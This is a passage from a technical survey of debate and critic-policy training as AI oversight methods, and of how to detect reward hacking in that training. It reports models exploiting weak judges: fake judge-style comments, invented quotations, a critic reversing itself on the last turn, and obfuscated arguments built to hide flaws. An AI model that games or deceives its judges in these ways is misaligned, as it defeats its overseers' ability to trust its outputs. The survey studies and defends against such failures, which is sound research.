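| A debate | 77% |

One-speech debates, in which neither side can respond to the other, gave the same accuracy as two-speech debates. Most of the nine-point gap between debate and a single persuader therefore comes from showing the judge a case for each answer. Irving and colleagues had expected refutation to account for much of the benefit.

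The opponent's larger effect may have been on what the models learned. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. The persuader quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues then tested both with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Success with the training judge and GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the persuaders. The persuader seems to have learned to exploit quirks of the training judge.

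This judge was capable enough but lacked information. A well-chosen quotation can settle a question about a story, but it helps less when the judge can't follow the argument.

### A critic in front of a weaker judge

Two experiments from 2026 used judges that could read everything but were less capable than the policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model supplies the reward. The judge, a smaller frozen model called Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right. The policy's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The policy and critic used the same weights. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers only to measure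 the results.

Without a critic, the policy soon exploited the judge, for example by adding comments written to look like the judge's own. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. This closed about 45% of the gap to training on the known answers, which reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has passed its peak. Part of the stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Slower training does not explain the higher peak as easily. Kenton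 and colleagues also matched policies and critics from neighbouring stages of training against each other and found no clear cycling.

This success depended on limiting each critique to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, which left the policy with little to learn from. Even with the limit, the critic drifted toward nitpicking, such as asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward came only from votes against the policy.

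When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting it to short answers, the critic began to invent quotations. Letting the policy respond to the critique restored accuracy to nearly its level with the standard judge, though the policy also began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

Changing the critic's reward may not be enough to fix this. In a separate test, they froze the policy and trained only the critic, using known answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for its own correct verdicts, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict. Apparently, a critic can detect an error and still fail to correct the judge's verdict.

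In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), the judge deteriorated much further. The policy and critic were a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. In the longer version of the game, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first critique and then call it wrong in its final turn, when the policy could no longer respond. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The policy still became more accurate than one trained on the judge's verdicts alone.

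That combination is possible as long as the judge rejects wrong solutions more often than right ones. Wells and colleagues report results from a single random seed. They blame the rules of their game, which never reward the critic for honesty and give it the last word. Kenton and colleagues' main game also has both features, so their word limit and stronger judge probably helped.

It is also unclear whether the critic in a debate has to keep learning. Kenton and colleagues mention early runs in which frozen critics did no better than no critic, but they give no figures. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, instead chose the best of up to 20 answers to each of ten programming problems. Choosing by the judge's verdict alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect, and also selecting the best critiques brought no significant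 gain. Ten problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and picking from samples can't produce the new tricks that models learn in training.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a way to predict when a critic will help. Without training any models, they compared five pairs of strong debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The critic raised those judges' scores on this task by 7 to 16 points. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good, the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it, and the critic didn't help. A developer could run this test before training, but only on questions with known answers, and a good result might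 not carry over to judging stories.

A panel of judges with different weaknesses might be harder to fool than a single judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests panels for this reason, but still describes judge exploitation as an open problem. Its title suggests that weak models are imperfect stand-ins for human judges.

### Errors that neither side can find

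All these games assume that a critic can locate an error if there is one. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that this assumption often fails. In debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal flaw without knowing where the flaw was. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the flaw either. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

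A number puzzle shows how this works. Suppose the policy claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than 89, so the policy splits its claim into four:

1. No number from 2 to 23 divides 8,051.
2. No number from 24 to 45 divides it.
3. No number from 46 to 67 divides it.
4. No number from 68 to 89 divides it.

Three of these subclaims are true and the last is false, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. A critic can find 83 by trying every number. For a number with several hundred digits, a standard test can quickly show that a factor exists, but no publicly known method can find it in a reasonable time. The critic can then show that one of the four subclaims is false but can't identify which one. If it challenges one, the policy splits that range into smaller ranges, and the critic still can't locate the factor.

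Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest side could explain that factors are hard to find. The physics arguments were more troubling because they looked like honest ones. To build such a misleading argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In one honest argument, the largest disagreement over any single step was between roughly 100% and 96%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

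### What this does to step scores

Splitting a question into pieces helps a critic that can check the pieces. For example, the critic could flag the date of Einstein's Nobel Prize because someone can look that date up. But suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one is wrong, and the critic can't tell which. Each step is then 99.9% likely to be right, so a critic that marks steps one at a time has good reason to pass them all. If its reward depends on accurate marks, passing every step earns 99.9% of the maximum reward.

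RL Tango's step reward gives each of K steps +1/K or −1/K, so the flawed argument earns 1, the same as a perfect one. If the critic found the error, the reward would still be 0.998. RL Tango also checked the final answer against a key, so a fatal error still greatly reduced the policy's reward. Without a key, the policy loses almost no reward for a fatal error, and it loses less the more steps it splits the argument into.

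Checking steps at random is slow. After 1,000 random checks, the chance of having found the wrong step is only 63%. Multiplying the step probabilities doesn't help either, because it gives the flawed argument's conclusion a 37% chance of being right and would give the same 37% to a sound argument with the same step probabilities. The critic also has the information that the flawed argument's steps can't all be right together, but separate step scores can't express this.

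Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had earlier proposed a debate that avoids splitting. The policy must write out its entire argument in steps that a person can judge, which for a large program means documenting how every piece of code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because the version people can judge may be too long to produce, even when the model's own computation was short.

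### Making the policy find the critic's mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but makes the policy, rather than the critic, find the error. The critic, called the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities, and the policy, called the prover, has to point out where they are wrong.

1. The policy answers the question, and the critic gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
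2. The policy splits its claim into a few subclaims.
3. The critic gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. For the prime number claim, it gives 0 to the case where all four are true and 1/4 to each case where exactly one is false. Each subclaim on its own is therefore 75% likely to be true.
4. The policy picks one subclaim and says whether the critic's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. That subclaim becomes the next claim to split.
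5. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

The policy's reward at each level is proportional to

a × (outcome − p),

where p is the critic's probability for the chosen claim and a is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. At the last level it comes from the person. At earlier levels it comes from a random draw from the critic's probabilities for the new subclaims, so the policy can also profit when the critic contradicts itself. The critic loses whatever the policy gains.

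Suppose a person could settle the four subclaims about the supposedly prime number immediately. If the policy picks one at random and labels it "too low", it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, for an average of zero. Choosing "too high" also averages zero. The policy can gain on average only if it locates the error better than the critic does. It also receives a small initial reward when the critic's first estimate agrees with its answer. Here it gets nothing, because the critic's estimate already reflects the standard test, which shows that the number isn't prime.

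An honest policy can win against a critic that gives unreasonably low probabilities. The policy responds "too low" each time and eventually reaches a claim where either the critic's probabilities are inconsistent or the person's verdict goes against the critic. The rewards grow from level to level so that this late win outweighs any earlier losses.

### What the guarantee assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest policy, even one that makes obfuscated arguments, there is a critic that keeps the policy's average reward low using a limited multiple of the policy's computation. The guarantee for honest policies requires two further conditions.

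One assumption behind the guarantee is that the policy can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument. The guarantee doesn't cover a model that reached the right answer by intuition and can't justify each step.

The other is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. Overturning any two of the eight removes the majority. If the two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 12 steps that must all hold, a 1/12 chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 12.

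The method can't distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones, so it rejects both. This is safer than accepting both, but it excludes many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in their original theorem's definition of stability.

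Stability also affects how much training is needed. With d levels of splitting, getting a useful signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates. With three levels and twelve subclaims per split, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,728 if ρ is 12. But the bound on the critic's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per split, which is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve, so the bound grows quickly as a conclusion is spread over more pieces of evidence.

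The proof shows that a suitable critic exists but doesn't show that training will find it. It constructs the critic with a form of gradient descent that no one could run in practice, because every step needs the true answers. In the proof, the policy also commits to a strategy before the critic responds, which is the reverse of the order in Anil and colleagues' game. Ordinary alternating updates may not reproduce the proof's order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to later work.

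The regress in this method ends with a person judging small claims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore lists good human input among the things debate still needs, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and assurance that training explores enough strategies. If people consistently misjudge some kind of small claim, the critic loses reward for estimating those claims correctly, just as the biography critic would if Wikipedia had a date wrong.

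## How can one tell that training is failing while the rewards look healthy?

Suppose the policy earns a reward for every biography that gets past the critic, and the critic never flags a sound one. At the start, 10 biographies in 100 are sound and the critic catches a third of the flawed ones, so 10 sound and 60 flawed biographies pass, or 70 in total. Later, 50 are sound and the critic catches 60% of the flawed ones, so 50 sound and 20 flawed biographies pass, which is again 70. Both models have improved a lot, yet both reward curves are flat. The curves would look the same if neither model had learned anything, or if each kept undoing the other's last gain.

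A rising curve is just as ambiguous. The pass rate would climb from 70% to 82% if the share of sound biographies rose from 10% to 46% while the critic stayed the same. It would also reach 82% if the biographies got no better but the critic's detection rate fell from 33% to 20%.

When two systems train against each other, one side's score can rise because the other side got worse. Researchers who evolve competing robots encountered this problem long before it arose in language model training. Simione and Nolfi (2019) describe it in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, where they bred robot predators and prey against each other. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such relative scores "effectively meaningless". The win rates in SPC and other self-play games have the same weakness.

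If one model both writes and grades the answers, the reward can also rise because the grading has become more permissive. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trains a model to grade its own answers against a checklist, and an update meant to improve the answers can have this side effect. The method therefore penalises "yes" verdicts on items that fail and keeps training the grader on labelled examples.

### True quality and the critic's error rates

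The most direct test is to measure the true quality of the policy's answers on tasks kept out of training. If an answer key exists, checking the training answers too takes little work, even if the reward doesn't use the key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked 25,600 training answers per run this way. The gap between the average reward and the true accuracy stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the accuracy. If there is no key, stronger models can be used instead, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate.

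Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a value estimator to predict whether a maths solution would be right, froze it, and used its prediction as the only reward for a four-billion-parameter policy. The average reward went from 0.19 above the true accuracy to 0.70 above it. Answers shrank by 73% within 100 steps, and held-out accuracy had fallen by 32 points by step 230.

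That gap would have revealed the problem, but it doesn't reveal every failure. In another run, Li and colleagues corrected the reward for the critic's bias toward short answers. The critic's average score then always stayed within 0.075 of the true accuracy on the training problems. But accuracy on the 2026 AIME, after rising from 21.2% to 29.2%, fell to 16.2%, which only the held-out test could show. In a third run, with answers cut off at 1,024 tokens, even the true accuracy on the training problems was misleading. It rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, while held-out accuracy at the normal length limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. So the held-out test needs to match the conditions in which people will use the policy.

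The critic needs to be tested separately on a fixed set of answers with known labels. *Who Drifted* (2026) calls this an anchor set and fixes its human labels before monitoring starts. Because the policy can't change these answers, any change in the verdicts on them must come from the critic. If the detection rate and the false-alarm rate both fall, the critic is becoming more lenient, and if both rise, it is becoming too strict. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a scoring model's agreement with the reference labels to its own initial level, because no single threshold suits every system, and calling in human auditors after a large enough drop.

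These rates should be measured at the threshold that training actually uses. A common alternative is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. Between two of Li and colleagues' checkpoints, the critic became slightly better at ranking answers, and its AUC rose from 0.923 to 0.930. But the whole scale of scores had shifted, so at a fixed threshold of about 0.52, the share of passed answers that were right fell from 80% to 54%.

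A fixed labelled set can miss the exploits that a policy finds, as it did with Cooper's frozen critic. In *TraceForge* (2026), a critic smaller than the policy scored well on held-out pairs by relying on shortcuts, and the policy learned nothing from it. A second labelled set, drawn regularly from the current policy's outputs, catches some of what the fixed set misses.

Some of the test cases should also come from outside the training loop. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) tested a critic of driving plans on plans whose true score was zero. The critic passed 16% of them in the cities where it had trained and 38% in Boston, where it had not. Updating the critic during the loop didn't fix this.

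A critic can predict outcomes very accurately even when the policy mostly fails, so its fit to the data is weak evidence of how well the policy is doing. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a value estimator explained more than 95% of the variation in outcomes late in runs whose reward had already collapsed.

### Length, claims and repetition

Tracking answer length is almost free because it requires no labels. In a later comparison by Li and colleagues, the policy shortened its answers by 35% when they left the critic's length bias uncorrected and lengthened them by 34% when they applied the full correction. Both policies ended less accurate than they began. A large change in length in either direction is therefore a reason to read some answers. Tracking length would also expose the empty programs that Singh and colleagues warn about.

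In the run that peaked at 29.2%, repetition was a better warning than answer length. The average answer stated its own result 1.8 times at first and 67.9 times by the end. This count correlated with held-out accuracy at −0.87, compared with −0.51 for length. This evidence comes from a single run, though, and other policies may fail without repeating themselves.

For factual writing, the number of checkable claims matters too, because a policy can look more accurate by saying less, as RLAC's policy did when trained against a frozen critic. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports a similar problem when a policy learns to correct or withdraw its own false statements. Withdrawing is easier to learn, so the method adjusts a weight during training to keep the ratio of corrections to withdrawals steady.

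### Testing every critic on every policy

None of these measurements shows directly whether the critic has forgotten how to catch an earlier policy's flaws. To check this, the trainer can save both models at intervals and test every saved critic on every saved policy. The table gives invented figures for the share of each policy's flawed biographies that each critic catches.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
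|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 65% | 40% | 30% |
| Critic 2 | 50% | 68% | 45% |
| Critic 3 | 35% | 55% | 70% |

Only the diagonal is visible during training. It rises from 65% to 68% to 70%, which looks like slow improvement in the critic, but both models change from one diagonal entry to the next. Within a column the biographies stay the same, so any change comes from the critic. The first column falls from 65% to 35%, so critic 3 has lost much of critic 1's ability to catch policy 1's flaws. It misses a flaw typical of policy 1 65% of the time, but one typical of policy 3 only 30% of the time. The policy can therefore earn more reward by returning to its earlier flaws, as the policy in RARO did when Cai and colleagues removed the replay buffer.

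Along each row the critic stays the same, so changes come from the policy. Critic 1 catches 65% of policy 1's flawed biographies but only 30% of policy 3's. The policy may have removed the obvious errors and kept the subtle ones, or swapped one kind of error for another. Distinguishing these requires the true number of flaws in each policy's biographies. The table should also be read alongside false-alarm rates, because a critic that flagged everything would score 100% in every cell.

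The test takes fairly little work. With 200 labelled biographies from each policy, half of them flawed, the three critics make 1,800 readings, and each biography needs only one label. A rate based on 100 flawed biographies has a margin of error of about nine points, so chance would not explain a fall from 65% to 35%. If training used a replay buffer, the old policies should write new biographies for the test, because the critic may otherwise recognise the ones it trained on.

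Li and colleagues built a grid like this from nine checkpoints of their critic and ten of the policy. Each policy answered the same 512 maths problems 32 times. Averaged over the ten policies, the critic's ability to rank attempts at the same problem rose from an AUC of 0.765 at the first checkpoint to 0.842 at the last. In a separate test on answers from an early policy, an early critic had an AUC of 0.91 and a later one 0.94, so the later critic had not forgotten how to judge early answers. But the policy's reward during that run came from an answer key, so fooling the critic would not have raised its reward. A policy trained against the critic's verdicts would be a harder test.

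In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed testing current players against their opponents' ancestors. Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, held tournaments between saved GAN generators and discriminators. In a large table of these match results, steady progress should appear as a smooth gradient, with later players beating older opponents by more, and regular cycling should appear as diagonal bands.

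Real tables are rarely so regular. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players of rock-paper-scissors and found that irregular cycles gave a patchwork pattern, which random drift can also produce. Of 22 published plots they examined, ten were patchworks and none showed regular bands. So a table can show forgetting clearly but may not show whether training is cycling. Counting each kind of flaw in each policy's answers, such as wrong places and wrong dates, would help to tell cycling from drift.

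A table built from one run also covers only the opponents that arose in that run. Simione and Nolfi distinguish progress against past opponents from progress against all possible ones. They cite earlier experiments in which robots that evolved against an archive of every past champion beat the archive but did worse overall than robots that evolved without it. In their own method, 10 robots out of a population of 80 evolve against 10 opponents, and the robots that do best against all 80 opponents survive. The other 70 opponents act as a validation set. For a critic, answers from a policy in a separate training run could serve as the validation set.

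### A simulation small enough to measure exactly

Outside toy problems, true quality can only be estimated from samples. In the blog post *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) built a toy problem with no sampling error. Every answer is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, which gives 4,096 possible answers. Each has a fixed true quality, hidden from the critic (which the post calls a judge). The policy and the critic are both small recurrent networks. The critic at first partly agrees with true quality, then updates on the policy's answers. Because there are so few possible answers, Sarr could calculate exactly the policy's average true quality and the average score the critic gives it.

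In five runs that updated the critic after every policy update, true quality rose in the first iteration and then barely improved, while the critic's score for the policy kept rising to the end. The critic's ranking of all the answers agreed less and less with their true quality. By the third iteration the policy was writing nearly the same answer every time, so it had little chance of finding a better one, and the critic was learning from an ever narrower set of answers.

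Sarr then changed how the critic was updated. In the table, agreement is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and true quality across all 4,096 answers.

| How the critic is updated | True quality at the end | Agreement with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| After every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Never | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| After every ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| After every ten, with corrections | 1.98 | 0.72 |
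| Several critics, scores averaged | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Reset towards its starting point at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Continual correction with true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Slowing the critic's updates gave the largest gain of any single practical change. The corrections used the true quality of a small random sample of answers, and they helped mainly when the critic was also updating slowly. The last row is an upper bound because it relies on access to true quality that real training doesn't have.

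Slower updates may help partly by avoiding occasional bad runs. One of the five baseline runs got stuck at a much lower quality and pulled the average down. Averaging several critics prevented this and raised the mean to 1.75 without improving the best runs. That increase is about half of the gain from slower updates. Sarr also tried several settings of each method and reported the best, which inflates the results for all of them.

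The agreement column shows that a fixed test set can mislead. The frozen critic, the reset critic and the slow critic with corrections all ended with an agreement of about 0.72, but their policies reached 1.61, 1.77 and 1.98. Agreement counts every possible answer equally, including thousands that the policy never writes, but the policy's training depends on whether the critic is right about the answers the policy can reach.

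The simulation has no prompts or language, and Sarr tested only one size of world and one type of network. It shows that reward and quality can diverge even in a very simple system, but the interval that worked best there, ten updates, probably isn't the best one for a large model.

### How often to update each model

Other work suggests updating the critic faster. As a policy improves, its answers become closer in quality. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that a critic trained on earlier answers then gives a weaker signal. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, freezing the critic lowered the policy's results on all five benchmarks.

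*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) does the most to keep the critic ahead of the policy. The policy is a flow language model with about 105 million parameters. It starts from random noise at every word position, refines all the positions together over many steps, and turns them into words only at the end. The critic reads a half-finished answer to a puzzle and predicts only the probability that a checking program will accept the result. Training then changes the policy's weights in the direction that raises this prediction fastest.

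Each round of training works like this:

1. The policy takes one step towards a higher score from the critic.
2. The updated policy completes 32 new answers, and the checking program marks them right or wrong.
3. The critic takes two steps on a buffer of recent answers and their marks.
4. Every ten rounds, the trainer measures the critic's AUC on the newest 256 answers. If it is below 0.9, the critic takes eight extra steps before the policy moves again.

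Training failed when the critic was frozen. On Game24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, the frozen critic's average prediction on the training batch rose from about 95% to near certainty, while the batch's true success rate fell from 78% to zero. Held-out accuracy peaked at 49.3% and ended at 0.5%, compared with a peak of 58.2% and a final 57.5% when the critic was updated. The collapse may be unusually severe because this policy, like a GAN's generator, can follow the slope of the critic's score directly.

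Han and colleagues compared updating the critic with never updating it, so their result doesn't show how much the AUC floor of 0.9 adds. Training can fail even when the critic stays above that floor. On Sudoku, the critic's AUC averaged about 0.98, but the policy's accuracy peaked early and then declined. The check also tests the critic at only one stage of a partial answer, although the policy learns from several stages.

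The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the critics learn from different information. Sarr's critic trains on the policy's answers without learning their true quality, so frequent updates mostly make it less accurate. Han and colleagues' critic gets new labels from an exact checker, so each update corrects its errors. It therefore makes sense to slow the critic when its labels are scarce, noisy or produced by the models themselves, and to give it extra training steps when correct labels are easy to get and the policy finds exploits quickly. A floor on the critic's accuracy is useful only if that accuracy is measured against outside labels, since a drifting critic could score perfectly against labels that repeat its own mistakes.

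A critic can also get too far ahead of the policy, as in the one-sided games where nearly every answer fails. To guard against this, *TraceForge* limits how long the critic trains before co-training starts, stopping once the critic gives a genuine piece of reasoning a probability at least 0.2 higher than a generated one. Training can also guard against both a weak and a strong critic, by adding critic steps when the critic does poorly on labelled answers and pausing them when the win rate is lopsided. *RL Tango* uses a fixed ratio of updates, which is simpler but can't adjust if one model starts learning faster.

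When there are too few labels to keep the critic accurate, they can be used to reward the policy directly. At the start of Li and colleagues' main runs, the frozen critic passed up to one percentage point more answers than were correct. After 300 steps, the excess was about five points. When the answer key replaced the critic on a random half of the answers, the excess on the other half was only 2.6 points.
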